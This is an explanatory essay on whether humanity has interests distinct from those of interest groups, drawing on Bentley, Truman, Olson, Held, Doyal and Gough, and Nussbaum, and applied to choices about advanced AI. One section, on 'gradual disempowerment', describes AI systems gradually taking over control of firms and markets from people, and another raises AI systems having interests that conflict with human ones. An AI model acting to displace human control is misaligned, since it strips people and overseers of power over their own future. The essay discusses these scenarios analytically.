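# Human interests as distinct from interest groups, and their use in judging choices about advanced AI

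## What it means to say that humanity has interests

In writing on politics and technology, human interests are the things that make people's lives go better or protect their ability to get what they want. Philosophers since Plato have argued over whether, and in what sense, a whole community can have interests. Artificial intelligence (AI) has revived the argument, because the companies that build it, the campaigners who want to restrain it and the researchers who study it all defend their positions by appealing to what is good or bad for humans in general.

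In OpenAI's *People must remain in control of the future* (30 November 2026), Sam Altman and Greg Brockman argue for limits on how capable AI becomes relative to people. They consider AI from commercial, national and human perspectives, and they want to preserve "humanity's control over its own future". *The Pro-Human AI Declaration* (2026) calls for keeping humans in charge of AI, and its endorsers include the American Federation of Teachers, the actors' union SAG-AFTRA, the Congress of Christian Leaders and the campaign group Pause AI. In *Artificial Intelligence, Values, and Alignment* (2020), the philosopher Iason Gabriel of the AI company DeepMind proposed, as a rough boundary for acceptable AI, that it should not harm human interests.

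"Keeping people in control of AI serves human interests" could mean that it benefits each of some eight billion people, that some people's gains outweigh other people's losses, or that it benefits a single thing called humanity. Grammar doesn't settle which meaning is right, because "humanity" takes a singular verb whether or not there is a single thing with a stake in the matter. Two people can therefore both accept the sentence while agreeing on very little.

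### Interests, preferences, values and rights

The definition of interest given above joins two ideas that philosophers often keep apart. For Gabriel, a person's interest is their well-being, meaning what is objectively best for them, and it includes goods such as health, security, shelter, education, autonomy and social relationships. Brian Barry, a British political philosopher who wrote on the public interest in the 1960s, held instead that a policy is in someone's interest if it "increases his opportunities to get what he wants" (quoted in Antunes 2026, *Hobbes and the Mitigated Adversative Account of Public Interest*). The two ideas mostly agree, but they conflict in cases like that of a compulsive gambler who inherits money, whose opportunities grow while their life probably gets worse. Barry's idea has a clear advantage for claims about the whole species, because nobody has to settle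 what a good life is before applying it.

Barry also held that interests are comparative. As Boot (2019) explains in *The Feasibility of a Public Interest Defense for Whistleblowing*, to call something in a person's interest is to relate that person to at least two policies. "The new minimum wage is in the cleaner's interest" is incomplete until someone names the alternative. A cleaner who keeps the job gains compared with no minimum wage but loses compared with a higher one. "AI serves humanity" is incomplete in the same way. The alternative might be no AI, slower AI, or the same AI under different owners, and whether the claim is true could depend on which is meant.

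A preference is what someone wants or would choose. People often prefer what is in their interest, but Gabriel gives several reasons to distinguish the two. People want things that harm them, out of ignorance or addiction. Some want to restrict or hurt others. People who have had little may come to want less, a point Gabriel takes from the economist Amartya Sen. A patient who refuses a vaccine because of a false rumour about its contents still has an interest in having it.

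Values also differ from interests. A value, in practice, is a belief about what is good and what people ought to promote, and it need not benefit the person who holds it. Someone can value the survival of a remote forest that they will never visit. A right is a claim that an individual holds against everyone else, and other people's gains do not simply cancel it. In Gabriel's example, punishing an innocent scapegoat might avert a riot, and so serve a society's collective interest, but still be wrong. Showing that a policy serves human interests is therefore not enough to show that anyone ought to adopt it.

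An interest group is a set of people who share a stake in a decision and act together to influence it. Left-handed people share a stake in the design of scissors, but they become an interest group only when some of them organise to press the manufacturers. James Madison, one of the framers of the US constitution, used the harsher word "faction". Galston (2007), in *An old debate renewed*, recalls that his definition required an impulse "adverse to the rights of other citizens" or to the lasting interests of the community. The plainer definition does not require such an impulse, so a teachers' union that campaigns for smaller classes is an interest group whether or not the pupils gain too. Many endorsers of *The Pro-Human AI Declaration* are interest groups in this sense, but that alone does not make their claims about humans false.

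Advanced AI means systems that match or surpass people at most intellectual work and can pursue a goal through many steps without anyone directing each one. "Superintelligence" is the usual word for systems far beyond human ability. Alignment is the degree to which an AI system, or an institution, does what people want or what is good for them. What people want and what is good for them can differ, and Gabriel separates six things an AI system might align with: a person's instructions, their intentions, the preferences their behaviour reveals, the preferences they would have if rational and informed, their interests, and values. When King Midas asked that everything he touched turn to gold, the result was perfectly aligned with his instructions. An AI assistant that refuses to order cigarettes for a smoker puts the smoker's interest ahead of a present preference, and whether that counts as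 aligned depends on which target its designers chose.

### Four readings of "human interests"

A universal interest is one that every human being has individually. The standard example is not starving. Checking whether an interest is universal means looking for it in each person separately. An interest can be universal even if no single action would serve everyone who has it. Two castaways with only enough food for one both have an interest in eating, but no division of the food would keep both alive.

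People have a common interest in a policy when it is better for every one of them than a stated alternative. Drivers have a common interest in a rule that everyone keeps to the same side of the road, compared with having no rule. If the choice is instead between staying on the left and switching to the right, they may no longer have a common interest, because people who have just bought cars built for driving on the left would lose by the switch.

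An aggregate interest is what a stated rule yields when everyone's interests or preferences are combined. Jeremy Bentham, the founder of utilitarianism, thought the interest of a community was nothing more than "the sum of the interests of the several members who compose it". Suppose the owners of ten flats have to decide on a lift. Six of them, on the upper floors, would each be $1,000 better off, and the four below would each be $2,000 worse off. A majority vote approves the lift by six to four. The sum goes the other way:

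6 × $1,000 − 4 × $2,000 = −$2,000

So the building has no single aggregate interest until someone specifies the rule for combining individual interests. Writers on the subject are not always careful about which rule they are using. In setting out Bentham's view, Boot moves within a few lines from totalling everyone's welfare to asking whether a policy benefits more people than it harms. These are separate tests, as the lift example shows.

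A unitary interest is one that humanity holds as a single subject and that cannot be reduced to the interests of individual people. Football supporters, for example, may insist that a merger is against their club's interest even if every player, employee and season-ticket holder would benefit. Many people distrust such claims when they are made about whole societies. Boot (2024), in *The Public Interest*, illustrates this distrust with Rambert, a character in Albert Camus's novel *The Plague*, who replies to an appeal to the public good that it is made up of each person's happiness. Someone who shares Rambert's view will deny that there is any "Public" over and above its members for whose sake they could be obliged to make sacrifices.

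The same claim about humanity's interests can be true on one reading and false on another. Boot's 2019 article discusses laws against pollution. Everyone has an interest in breathable air, so the universal claim is true. But a factory owner may earn enough from polluting to outweigh the harm that dirty air does to their health. The law is then not better for *everyone* than having no law, so it is not in the common interest. Its total benefits across the whole population would very probably still outweigh its total harms.

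Whether slowing the development of superintelligence serves human interests also depends on what "human interests" means. Everyone has an interest in not dying in a disaster caused by AI, but delay could harm a patient whose only hope is a drug that faster AI research might find, so there may be no common interest in either slowing down or carrying on. Adding up people's interests could favour either choice, depending on how likely the disaster is and whether people not yet born are counted, and a vote among the living could go against the result. Someone who thinks of humanity as a subject with interests of its own might favour delay even if it did more harm than good to everyone now alive. People who argue about the claim without saying which meaning they intend will probably misunderstand each other.

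These distinctions come partly from the American philosopher Virginia Held, who sorted theories of the public interest in *The Public Interest and Individual Interests* (1970). Her "preponderance" theories place the public interest wherever the greater weight of individual interests lies. According to Antunes, Held found this idea in Thomas Hobbes, where the weight comes from force, and in David Hume, where it comes from opinion, and she grouped Bentham's sum of individual interests with them. Her "common interest" theories look for interests that all members of the public share. Her "unitary" theories, of which Aristotle's is the usual example, apply one moral standard to both the citizen and the state, so private and public interests cannot justifiably conflict.

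Held's three classes match the four readings only loosely. The castaway example gives a reason to separate universal from common interests, but Held's classes do not separate them. Aristotle's view that city and citizen aim at the same good life also differs from the claim that humanity is a subject with interests of its own. Later writers have revised the classification too. Boot adds a procedural account, on which the public interest is whatever a fair democratic process produces. When that process is a vote, the public interest amounts to an aggregate interest, with the added condition that the aggregation rule be fair.

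A larger difference is that Held was writing about the public of a political community. In a passage that Antunes quotes, she argued that judgements of public interest presuppose some method of deciding between rival claims, and therefore a political system, however primitive. Humanity has no government that could decide between such claims. Anyone who applies the idea to humanity has to find a substitute, or show that some claims about human interests are true or false without one.

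### Why AI sharpens the question

Disputes about the public interest have usually concerned a state and its citizens, who can vote out the people who made the decision. With advanced AI, a small number of companies and governments make choices that affect people everywhere, including people in countries that have no AI industry and no say over the industry elsewhere. Adopting the limit that OpenAI proposes would be such a choice, and so would deciding to have no limit. Some AI companies name humanity as the beneficiary in their founding missions.

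Another worry is that ordinary competition could reduce people's influence. OpenAI's *The Silent Consensus*, an essay that gives its writer's views and not necessarily the company's, asks readers to imagine a firm whose AI systems can do research, negotiate contracts, allocate capital and manufacture almost without human labour. If people only slow the firm down, its owners have a strong incentive to hand control to the AI systems. If firms across the economy did the same, markets could end up serving the demands of machines as much as those of people. Researchers use the term "gradual disempowerment" for the general thesis that people could lose influence step by step in this way.

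The essay leaves open how power would be distributed. In one possible outcome, a few people hold extraordinary wealth and power over a disempowered mass. Avoiding that future is in the interest of most humans, but hardly in the interest of those few. In another, everyone loses power together, and avoiding that looks much more like a common interest. The essay also allows that machines which held humans in high regard might make them very well off. The two parts of the definition of interest would then conflict, since people's lives would go better while their power to shape the world shrank. Whether such a future serves human interests depends on how much weight well-being is given relative to control, which cannot be settled by the meaning of "interests" alone.

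AI may also change what the word "human" adds to the phrase "human interests". When people argue over a town's budget, nobody needs to specify that the interests at stake are human. Gabriel asks whether people designing AI should consider only the interests of people now alive, or also those of future generations, animals and other forms of sentient life. If some AI systems came to have interests of their own, they might belong to that last group. "Human interests" would then refer to one side of a possible conflict, and humanity might itself look rather like an interest group.

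### What a defence of the concept has to show

The idea of a public interest has often been criticised, and Boot collects the main objections. Critics have called it empty. Karl Marx and Friedrich Engels thought it let the powerful present their own interests as everybody's. Others doubt that it has any use in societies whose members want very different things, or fear that demagogues will use it to demand sacrifices. These objections apply at least as strongly to the idea that humanity has interests, and a defence of that idea has to meet three requirements.

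The concept has to be coherent, meaning that on at least one of the four readings, a statement about human interests would be true under some conditions and false under others. A defender only needs to say which reading they mean and keep to it.

A claim about humanity's interests must not be a disguise for the interest of one group. To test this, we can ask whether the claim is also true of people outside the speaker's group who have different stakes, comparing the policy with the alternative they would actually face. This is a better test than looking at who is speaking, because OpenAI sells AI and an actors' union has jobs to protect, but either could still be right about what is in everyone's interest.

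People must be able to use the concept of humanity's interests to settle at least some real choices. Whistleblowing shows the problems that arise when a concept of this kind is too vague. Boot points out that scholars, courts and whistleblower laws all use the public interest to justify disclosures, but none of them defines it. Officials who know of wrongdoing cannot tell whether the justification would cover them, so many stay silent, and critics accuse judges of deciding cases by their own idiosyncratic views. The concept need not settle every choice, though. Galston argues that an idea of the public interest can leave many controversies unresolved and still clarify them and narrow the range of acceptable answers.

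It is hard to meet all of these demands at once. "Humans need food and air" is coherent and favors no faction, but it will rarely help anyone choose between two AI policies. "People flourish only when they work for a living" would settle many such choices, but many people would see it as making one group's way of life the standard for everyone else. Anyone who defends the idea that humanity has interests needs claims between these two, and many political scientists over the years have denied that any exist.

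## The argument that only groups have interests

The most influential of these denials came from Arthur Bentley, a Chicago journalist who tried in *The Process of Government* (1908) to explain politics entirely through the activity of groups. Scholars largely ignored his wider argument for more than thirty years. The political scientist David Truman then built on it in *The Governmental Process* (1951), and the idea that politics consists of groups putting pressure on one another became close to orthodoxy in American universities. The idea also spread outside universities. In a 2008 post on Econlib, one writer remembers his father chiding him for using the words "public interest" in an essay, because there was no such thing.

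### From factions to groups

Bentley and Truman were reworking an older American idea. In *Federalist* No. 10 (1787), an essay defending the proposed US constitution, James Madison argued that a free society will always have factions, chiefly because people own different kinds and amounts of property. He thought nobody could remove the causes of faction without removing liberty, so he looked for a way to limit the effects. He argued that a large republic would have so many factions that any one of them would rarely command a majority. Bentley and Truman kept the competing factions but dropped the idea that the community has lasting interests, which Madison's definition of a faction had taken for granted.

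Bentley wanted political science to use only what an observer can see people doing. He rejected feelings and ideas as causes because he thought nobody could measure them. He defined a group as a number of people who act together, or tend to, and one person can belong to many groups at once. For example, when Congress was debating a meat inspection law in 1906, every cattle-raiser had one interest as a producer and another as a consumer. Many sided with the producers and opposed the bill, while a much smaller number supported it.

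Bentley treated an interest as the same thing as the group that pursues it. "There is no group without its interest," he wrote, and he saw no point in asking which of the two came first. In his view, researchers have to identify a society's interests by watching what its people do. They must not simply believe what a group says about itself, or credit people with an "objective utility", meaning a benefit that an outsider thinks they would get. He compared such benefits to undiscovered gold under a mountain and called them "a social nullity".

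Bentley held that groups exist only in relation to one another. Wherever one group takes part in politics, another faces it, so every political question divides the society debating it, and no interest belongs to the society as a whole. People who claim to speak for the whole society, in his view, are usually presenting their own group's demand as everybody's, a suspicion Marx and Engels had already voiced about ruling classes. Bentley also argued that if everyone really shared an interest, it would already be an established condition and nobody would be discussing it.

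Bentley applied this even to hard cases. He denied that society has an interest in airy, light lodgings for all its citizens, because he could find no such interest among all the tenants of his day, let alone all the landlords. He also rejected the claim that murder is against the social interest. Professional thieves kill for gain, he argued, and railways, food manufacturers and sweatshops routinely kill people, so killing serves some existing interests.

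Truman gave psychology a larger role than Bentley did. He defined an interest group as one that makes claims on other groups because of one or more attitudes its members share. But he agreed with Bentley that no interest is shared by a whole society. The economist Mancur Olson (1965), in *The Logic of Collective Action*, quotes Truman's remark that a group theory need not account for a "totally inclusive interest", "because one does not exist". Truman pointed out that even a nation at war contains pacifists, conscientious objectors and spies.

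### What opposition proves

People who spend money on fighting a law have usually worked out how it would affect them, so their opposition is good evidence, though not proof, that they would lose by it. Suppose an employer offers a 3% pay rise and the union turns it down because its members want 5%. Every member opposes the offer, but interests are comparative, as Brian Barry held, and every member would be better off with 3% than with the present wage. In a lot of political opposition, the parties likewise agree that some deal would be better than none, but they fight over which deal.

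People also oppose things that would benefit them, either by mistake or because of their values. A wealthy pensioner might campaign against raising pensions, including her own, because she would rather the money went to schools. In his wartime examples, Truman counts both a spy in the enemy's pay and a pacifist as having interests opposed to the nation's. The spy does stand to gain from defeat, but the pacifist may simply believe that killing is wrong, and would suffer from an invasion as much as the neighbours would. Truman could group them together only because he had defined interests in terms of attitudes.

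Bentley did not treat spoken opposition as proof of a contrary interest. He said he had identified several men who denounced President Theodore Roosevelt in all their spare time and yet were being led and represented by him. He thought that even revolutionaries have many of their interests represented by the government they are trying to destroy. The observation is shrewd, but it weakens his general claim. If hostile words are not enough to show a contrary interest, he needs to find hostile action against every policy, and far fewer policies meet with that.

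In his remarks about murder, Bentley confuses an interest in killing with an interest in not being killed. A thief may gain by killing somebody and still have an interest in not being killed himself, so the existence of murderers is compatible with a universal interest in not being murdered. Bentley can fairly say that a particular law against killing will leave some people worse off, such as the factory owner who has to pay for safety guards on the machines. That keeps the law from being in the common interest, but it doesn't affect the aggregate reading of "human interests".

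The argument that a truly general interest would already be settled is no better, because everyone can share an interest and still not know how to serve it, or disagree about who should pay. For thousands of years everyone had an interest in not catching smallpox, but for most of that time no one knew how to prevent it. When inoculation and then vaccination arrived, people argued fiercely about both, though hardly anyone wanted the disease.

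### Interests that nobody has acted on

Bentley's claim that there are no interests without groups is true only because he defines an interest as the activity of a group, so no evidence could count against it. In the same way, a doctor who defined illness as whatever brings people to the surgery would never find an undiagnosed disease, but this would tell us nothing about anyone's health. If a million people drink contaminated water and none of them does anything about it, then by Bentley's definition they have no interest in clean water yet, or at least none that political scientists may discuss. Most people would say they do have one, but either don't know it or haven't acted on it.

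Bentley's comparison with buried gold can be used against his argument. A farmer who sells the mountain for the price of its grass loses a fortune, even if nobody knows the gold is there. Bentley is right to leave the gold out in the sense that it plays no part in anyone's decisions until someone finds it.

A good defence of the definition is that it suits Bentley's purpose. He wanted to explain why governments pass the laws they pass, and an interest that moves nobody to act can't explain a law. He also limited his conclusion to social science, writing that anyone who brings in the "social whole" by way of objective utilities has left that field. On this reading he was giving advice about method, and he could have accepted that a policy might be good for every citizen while insisting that this fact did not cause its adoption. Elsewhere he went further. The Econlib post repeats his statement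 that "there is nothing which is best literally for the whole people", which is a claim about what is good for people. His method gives it no support, because it deliberately ignores that question.

Bentley did not keep to his own definition. In his example, heavy carts with narrow wheels are breaking up a city's pavements. A few taxpayers organise to demand wider tyres, and the cart owners resist. The other taxpayers suffer just as much damage, but they are indifferent, and many don't know about the campaign. Bentley predicts that the campaign will win, partly because it "genuinely represents" these people and they will come to know their own interest "if sufficiently goaded". He calls this a tendency to action and counts it as activity. But a tendency that appears only under provocation is hard to tell apart from an interest that people have before they act.

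If only actual activity counts, the indifferent taxpayers have no interest in wider tyres, and Bentley cannot explain why their numbers help the campaign. If tendencies also count, then unorganised people have interests, and he needs another reason to deny that everyone could share an interest. Truman later saw part of this difficulty, writing in his encyclopedia entry *Political Group Analysis* that Bentley had used "group" so broadly that it could mean almost any pattern of activity. He also judged that nobody had yet made groups the basis of a satisfactory general theory of politics.

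Bentley's other possible reason is that a group needs an opposing group, but it is not obvious why it would. The inhabitants of a valley may all want to keep a river out of their houses, and the river is not a group of people. Bentley considered a similar case, a tribe united in its observances against a community of demons. He replied that the demons would turn out to stand for groups within the tribe, and that if people never broke the tribe's rules, some powerful group was probably suppressing those who might. That may be true of some tribes, but he offers no evidence that it must be true of all of them, and his reply is hard to apply to a flood.

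### Potential groups and the rules of the game

Olson describes two reasons Truman gave for why organised lobbies do not simply take whatever they like. First, memberships overlap. Manufacturers who want a tariff are also consumers and churchgoers, so an association that demands too much will alienate some of its own members. Second, unorganised people form "potential groups". Consumers would organise against a high enough tariff, and politicians know this, so they treat consumers with some care in advance. Truman insisted that government can be described as the product of group activity only if these unorganised interests are counted.

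Among them, Truman gave a special place to the "rules of the game", widely shared expectations about fair dealing, such as that elections will be honest and that officials will not jail their critics. Bentley had used the same phrase for the habits that restrain conflict. He noted that armies fight without poisoning springs or butchering the wounded. Truman gave the rules a larger role. Most people never join a society to defend honest elections, but a group caught cheating loses standing with the public and sometimes with its own members.

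This is a large concession, because Truman now accepts that some interests exist before anyone organises, and that nearly everyone in a society shares some of them. The interest in honest elections may still not be "totally inclusive", since a would-be dictator has no stake in them. But it is much wider than the interest of any lobby, and people can appeal to it against lobbies, which is most of what people wanted from the idea of a public interest.

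At a round table in Chicago in 1958, a participant named Bane said that there was no interest of the whole public, only particular interests. The other panellists did not accept this, and Bane did not defend it. Another participant, Roy Larsen, suggested that the process of compromise might itself be a large part of the public interest. The economists James Buchanan and Gordon Tullock took up Larsen's idea in *Pressure Groups, Special Interests, and the Constitution*, a chapter of their 1962 book *The Calculus of Consent*. They argued that we should expect to find only particular interests in any single vote, some of which win while others lose. They placed the public interest in the rules for making decisions, which people can judge over a long series of votes. A farmer who loses today's vote on grain prices may still gain from living under rules that settle such questions by voting. They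 admitted that this argument fails where the same coalition expects to win every time, because the permanent losers would have no reason to agree to the rules.

Buchanan and Tullock put less weight on overlapping memberships. A member of a trade association is also a consumer, but on a question about the association's own industry, the member's stake as a producer is usually much larger. Suppose a steel tariff raises a steelworker's wages by $3,000 a year and living costs by $50. Being a consumer will not make that worker a moderate on steel tariffs. Giving every group equal power would not help much either. Each group would win some special favours at the expense of all the others, and over time they would share the losses from this mutual exploitation more evenly without reducing them.

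It is also hard to say what would count as evidence against potential groups. As Olson observed, if people suffer from a policy and fail to organise, Truman's followers can always reply that the harm was not serious or that there was no group interest. To make progress, somebody had to work out whether people with a shared interest would organise to defend it.

### Why a widely shared interest may have no group behind it

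Olson answered that in large groups they usually would not, even if they were perfectly rational and agreed about what they wanted. He was concerned with what he called collective goods, which nobody can feasibly withhold from one member of a group while others enjoy them. Examples include clean air over a city and a law that helps every firm in an industry. In general, achieving any purpose that a group's members have in common is also a collective good.

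Let V be what the good is worth to the whole group, F the fraction of that benefit which goes to one particular member, and C the total cost of providing it. The member's own gain is F × V. He or she comes out ahead by paying the whole bill alone only if:

F × V > C, or equivalently F > C ÷ V

Suppose a safeguard for a city's water supply costs $10 million and is worth $100 to each of a million residents, or $100 million in total. If the residents could act as one person, they would buy it, since they would be $90 million better off. But a resident who paid for it alone would spend $10 million to get $100 of benefit.

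If every resident chipped in $10, each would be $90 ahead. But one resident's $10 makes no noticeable difference. If enough of the others pay, the safeguard gets built and the resident who kept the money enjoys it anyway. If too few pay, the $10 is wasted. Either way, a resident who cares only about their own gain does better by not contributing, and because the same reasoning applies to all of them, the collection raises nothing.

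Now add a firm that would lose $20 million if the safeguard went ahead. If $1 million spent on lobbying would reduce the chance of adoption by ten percentage points, the firm saves $2 million on average by spending it. A resident who could shift the odds by the same amount in the other direction would gain $10 on average for the same outlay. The firm hires lobbyists and the residents do not. Yet even with the firm's loss included, the safeguard would do more good than harm:

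$100 million − $10 million − $20 million = $70 million

A follower of Bentley who visited the city would find one active group and record one interest, missing the interest that a million people share.

Olson called groups like the residents "latent", because they have a power to act that they do not normally use. Smaller or more unequal groups can find it easier to act. If the city contained a hotel company to which clean water was worth $12 million, the company would gain by buying the safeguard alone, and everyone else would get it free. Olson called such a group "privileged". He noticed that in these cases the small members exploit the large ones, and he thought this helped to explain why large countries pay more than their share of the costs of alliances like NATO. Between the two kinds are groups in which no member would pay alone but each would notice if another dropped out, and these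 may or may not cooperate.

Even a privileged group will usually buy too little of a good whose amount can vary. A member who pays alone keeps spending until their share of the group's extra benefit equals the extra cost. Someone who receives a tenth of the total benefit will therefore stop when the next dollar would bring the group less than $10, although the group as a whole would gain from more spending until the next dollar brought in only $1.

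All this gets worse as a group grows. Each member's share of the benefit shrinks, a handful of members are less likely to have enough at stake to act by themselves, and organising gets more expensive. Olson said that large groups do act when individuals have a reason to take part other than the shared good. A union may be able to make membership compulsory, and an association may offer its members services that outsiders can't get. States are the clearest case. Despite patriotism, and although nearly everyone benefits from law and order, no major modern state has been able to fund itself through voluntary contributions, so states have to levy taxes.

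A tax of $10 a head could also pay for the safeguard, but someone has to persuade the government to levy it. Olson argued that this campaign is itself a collective good. The residents would share the benefits of a successful lobby whether or not they had supported it, so each would again have little reason to contribute. He thought that Bentley and Truman had overlooked this, and he accused them of an "anarchistic fallacy". The anarchists Mikhail Bakunin and Peter Kropotkin had expected people to cooperate spontaneously once the state was gone, because they would need to, and the group theorists expected people to form lobbies for the same reason.

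Bentley assumed that the larger interest would tend to win in the end, as with the cart wheels, so he took silence to mean that little was at stake. If Olson is right, silence may only mean that the stake is spread over very many people. The broadest interests would then be among the worst organised. Olson did not try to prove that any interest extends to the whole species, but his theory allows for one. He remarks that one collective good may benefit only two people while another benefits the whole world. He also warns that a good for one group can harm others, as a tariff does, so calling something a "public good" does not show that everyone gains.

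His theory assumes that people mostly look after their own interests, and he thought it less useful for religious and charitable organisations. People do give money and time to campaigns whose outcome doesn't depend on them, because they believe in the cause or because their friends are involved. A politician looking for votes could also promise the safeguard without waiting for the residents to ask, so that they would only have to vote. This is close to what Truman had in mind. But a person with $100 at stake has little reason to find out which candidate voted for the safeguard, whereas the firm will certainly know. This sort of reasoning can't settle how much attention governments pay to unorganised people.

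### Whose wishes American policy follows

Martin Gilens and Benjamin Page tried to measure influence on US policy in *Testing Theories of American Politics* (2014). They collected 1,779 survey questions from 1981 to 2002, each asking a national sample whether it favoured a proposed policy change. They then checked whether the government made each change within four years. They estimated support among people at the middle of the income distribution and among people at the 90th percentile, whom they used as a stand-in for the economic elite. They also worked out the positions of 43 powerful interest groups and industries on every proposal, and combined them into an index running from strong opposition to strong support.

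When Gilens and Page looked at each group separately, policies were more likely to be adopted if average citizens favoured them, and the same was true for the affluent and for interest groups. They then put the preferences of all three into one statistical model, with each scaled from 0 to 1. The coefficient was 0.76 for the affluent and 0.56 for interest groups. For average citizens it fell from 0.64 to 0.03, which is statistically indistinguishable from zero. They concluded that average citizens often get what they want, but mainly because the affluent tend to want the same things.

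Other political scientists have challenged this. In *Testing Inferences about American Politics* (2015), Omar Bashir noted that the model explains only about 7% of the variation in outcomes. He also used simulations to argue that it can badly underestimate the influence of average citizens, because their preferences correlate so closely with those of the affluent (0.78, on Gilens and Page's figures). In *When Do the Rich Win?* (2017), Alexander Branham, Stuart Soroka and Christopher Wlezien reanalyzed the same data and found that majorities of the middle and of the rich agreed on about 90% of the proposals. On the 185 where they differed, the rich got their way 53% of the time and the middle 47%. That is a much smaller advantage than the coefficients suggest, although counting majorities ignores how large each majority was.

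These criticisms mostly concern the comparison between middle-income and rich Americans. Another result matters more for Bentley's thesis and does not depend on the disputed model. The interest groups' combined position on a proposal had almost no correlation (0.04) with what average citizens wanted. Business groups leaned slightly against the public's preferences, and membership organisations leaned slightly towards them. Someone who added up the positions of the most powerful lobbies would therefore have learned almost nothing about what Americans wanted.

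The study measures preferences, so it can't show that lobbies work against the public's *interests*. But its findings make it hard to believe that the balance of organised pressure reflects the stakes of everyone affected. Bentley thought the outcome of group pressures was reasonably fair, and Olson reads Truman as, if anything, more confident of this. The sample covers the most prominent groups in one country over two decades, and smaller or more local organisations might reflect public opinion better.

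### When officials accept the theory

Theodore Lowi, another American political scientist, worried about governments treating the group theory as a guide to good practice. In *The End of Liberalism* (1969) he used the term "interest-group liberalism" for a habit he saw across American government. Congress would pass a law with a worthy but vague aim, and an agency would settle the details by bargaining with whichever organised groups cared most. Officials regarded the outcome as fair because the affected parties had agreed to it. If the public interest is only the result of bargaining between groups, there are no grounds for saying that such an outcome is against the public interest.

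Agriculture was one of Lowi's main examples. Committees of local farmers, chosen by other farmers, helped to run the federal programmes that supported crop prices and limited planting. Taxpayers and shoppers paid for these programmes but had no place on the committees, and farm labourers usually had none either. Lowi objected both that such arrangements were unequal and that they made the inequality impossible to challenge. A bargain only records what its participants would accept, so it gives outsiders no legal standard to appeal to.

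He wanted legislatures to write clear rules, and courts to strike down laws that delegate power without them. Critics can reply that some subjects are too technical or change too quickly for clear rules. A more awkward objection is that a clear law can still favor special interests. The US tariff of 1930 set exact duties on thousands of goods, many at the request of the firms that made the goods. Clear drafting helps people see who gains from a law, but legislators still need some way to judge whether those gains are worth what everyone else pays.

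## Interests that every human being has

One way to judge a law is to work out what every person needs, whatever groups they belong to, and then check whether the law leaves anyone without it. Bentley found no social interest in airy, light lodgings because he looked for tenants who were demanding them. A needs theorist would check whether the lodgings harmed the tenants' health. If damp and smoke make people ill wherever they live, every tenant has an interest in a dry, ventilated room, even if they have never complained.

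On the universal reading of "human interests", a human interest is one that each human being has individually. This standard is demanding, because a single person without the interest would refute the claim, and nobody can check eight billion people. Philosophers who defend universal interests therefore argue mostly from what anyone would need to live and act at all. Survey researchers have added evidence from many countries about what is associated with a good life, though it bears on the question less directly than it may seem.

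### From any aim to health and autonomy

Len Doyal and Ian Gough, two British social theorists, made an argument of this kind in *A Theory of Human Need* (1991). They accept that people want very different things. A monk and a property developer may have no ambitions in common, but both have to stay alive long enough to pursue their own, and both need a mind that can form an aim, choose a way of pursuing it and notice when it isn't working. Doyal and Gough took this idea from Immanuel Kant, who had argued that people can act and be responsible only if they have the physical and mental capacity to do so. They concluded that physical health and autonomy are the basic needs of every human being.

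Doyal and Gough define autonomy as the ability to make informed choices about what to do and how to do it. Gough's *Lists and thresholds* names three things that raise or lower it: a person's cognitive and emotional capacity, their understanding of their own culture, and the range of socially significant things they have a chance to do. Even badly oppressed people make choices, so making choices does not show that someone has enough autonomy. Doyal and Gough call a higher level "critical autonomy". This is the ability to question the rules of one's own culture and to change them or leave, and it requires some political freedom.

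Going without something they want may only disappoint people, but on this theory going without something they need seriously harms them, meaning that it leaves them fundamentally less able to pursue whatever they think good. A person can suffer this harm without feeling unhappy. *To Have a Need* (Colton, 2023) draws a similar line between the need for rent money, which matters morally, and a smoker's need for a match, which does not.

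The argument suits Brian Barry's account of interests, because health and autonomy help people to get nearly anything they might want.

Strictly, though, the argument shows only that a person must be alive and minimally competent to have aims and act on them. People in terrible health have written books and governed countries. To get from bare survival to good health, Doyal and Gough add that everyone has an interest in taking part in the life of their society without serious, arbitrary limits, which they call "our most basic human interest". A hermit might disagree. The best answer is probably that meeting these needs protects a person's ability to pursue aims over a whole life, including aims they don't have yet, and some hermits do later return to society. This answer is weaker for a dying patient who wants only to die soon. That patient may no longer have an interest in surviving longer,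 but still has one in autonomy, which allows them to refuse treatment.

### From needs to things a government can provide

A housing minister can't work out what to build from needs as general as "health" and "autonomy". People meet the same need with different things, such as rice in one place and cassava in another, which Doyal and Gough call "satisfiers". They then look for properties of satisfiers that help to meet the need in any culture. For example, every adequate diet supplies enough energy, and every adequate dwelling keeps out the weather and disease-carrying insects.

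Doyal and Gough call these properties "intermediate needs" and sort them into eleven groups. Six mainly serve health: nutritious food and clean water, protective housing, safe workplaces, a safe physical environment, safe birth control and childbearing, and appropriate health care. The other five mainly serve autonomy: a secure childhood, close relationships, physical security, economic security and education. An item belongs on the list only if it contributes to health or autonomy everywhere. Doyal and Gough left out sexual relationships because some people live healthy, autonomous lives without them.

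Evidence can therefore change the list. Doyal and Gough rely on medicine and the social sciences to show what causes harm, and on anthropology to show whether it does so across cultures. They also want experts to listen to the people whose needs are in question, who may know things about their own lives that the experts don't. One of their test cases is severe depression, which people in different societies explain in incompatible ways. They cite evidence that sufferers everywhere nonetheless report hopelessness and lack of energy, and that these symptoms disable them in similar ways.

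Doyal and Gough also define "enough" of each satisfier as the smallest amount that produces the best attainable level of health or autonomy. Extra amounts usually bring smaller and smaller gains, and eventually none. For example, a sailor with scurvy benefits greatly from the first few lemons but not at all from the hundredth.

### Capabilities and human rights

The American philosopher Martha Nussbaum arrived at a similar list by starting from capabilities, meaning what people are actually able to do and be, and asking which ones a life worthy of human dignity requires. Her ten are life; bodily health; bodily integrity; senses, imagination and thought; emotions; practical reason; affiliation; relations with other species; play; and control over one's environment. According to Crooked Timber's *Martha Nussbaum’s Creating Capabilities* (2011), a review of one of her later books, governments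 have a duty to bring everyone up to a minimum level of each. Nussbaum treats the ten as separate, so a state cannot make up for a lack of bodily safety by providing more play.

Nussbaum's theory handles cases where people choose to go without something better than Doyal and Gough's does. She wants governments to make sure that adults *can* do the things on her list, and then to leave the choice to them. Someone who fasts for religious reasons may go as hungry as someone who is starving, but could eat. Gough concedes that his own theory underplays this difference, and that adopting the distinction would help to answer the charge of paternalism. He is less convinced that living in relation to animals and nature should rank alongside bodily integrity, since Nussbaum admits that people disagree about it.

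The two theories overlap considerably, although Doyal and Gough worked independently of Nussbaum. The needs they call health and autonomy are close to her bodily integrity and practical reason, and social participation is close to her affiliation. This overlap is mildly encouraging, but all three were Western academics writing in the same period, so their agreement is weak evidence of what people elsewhere would say.

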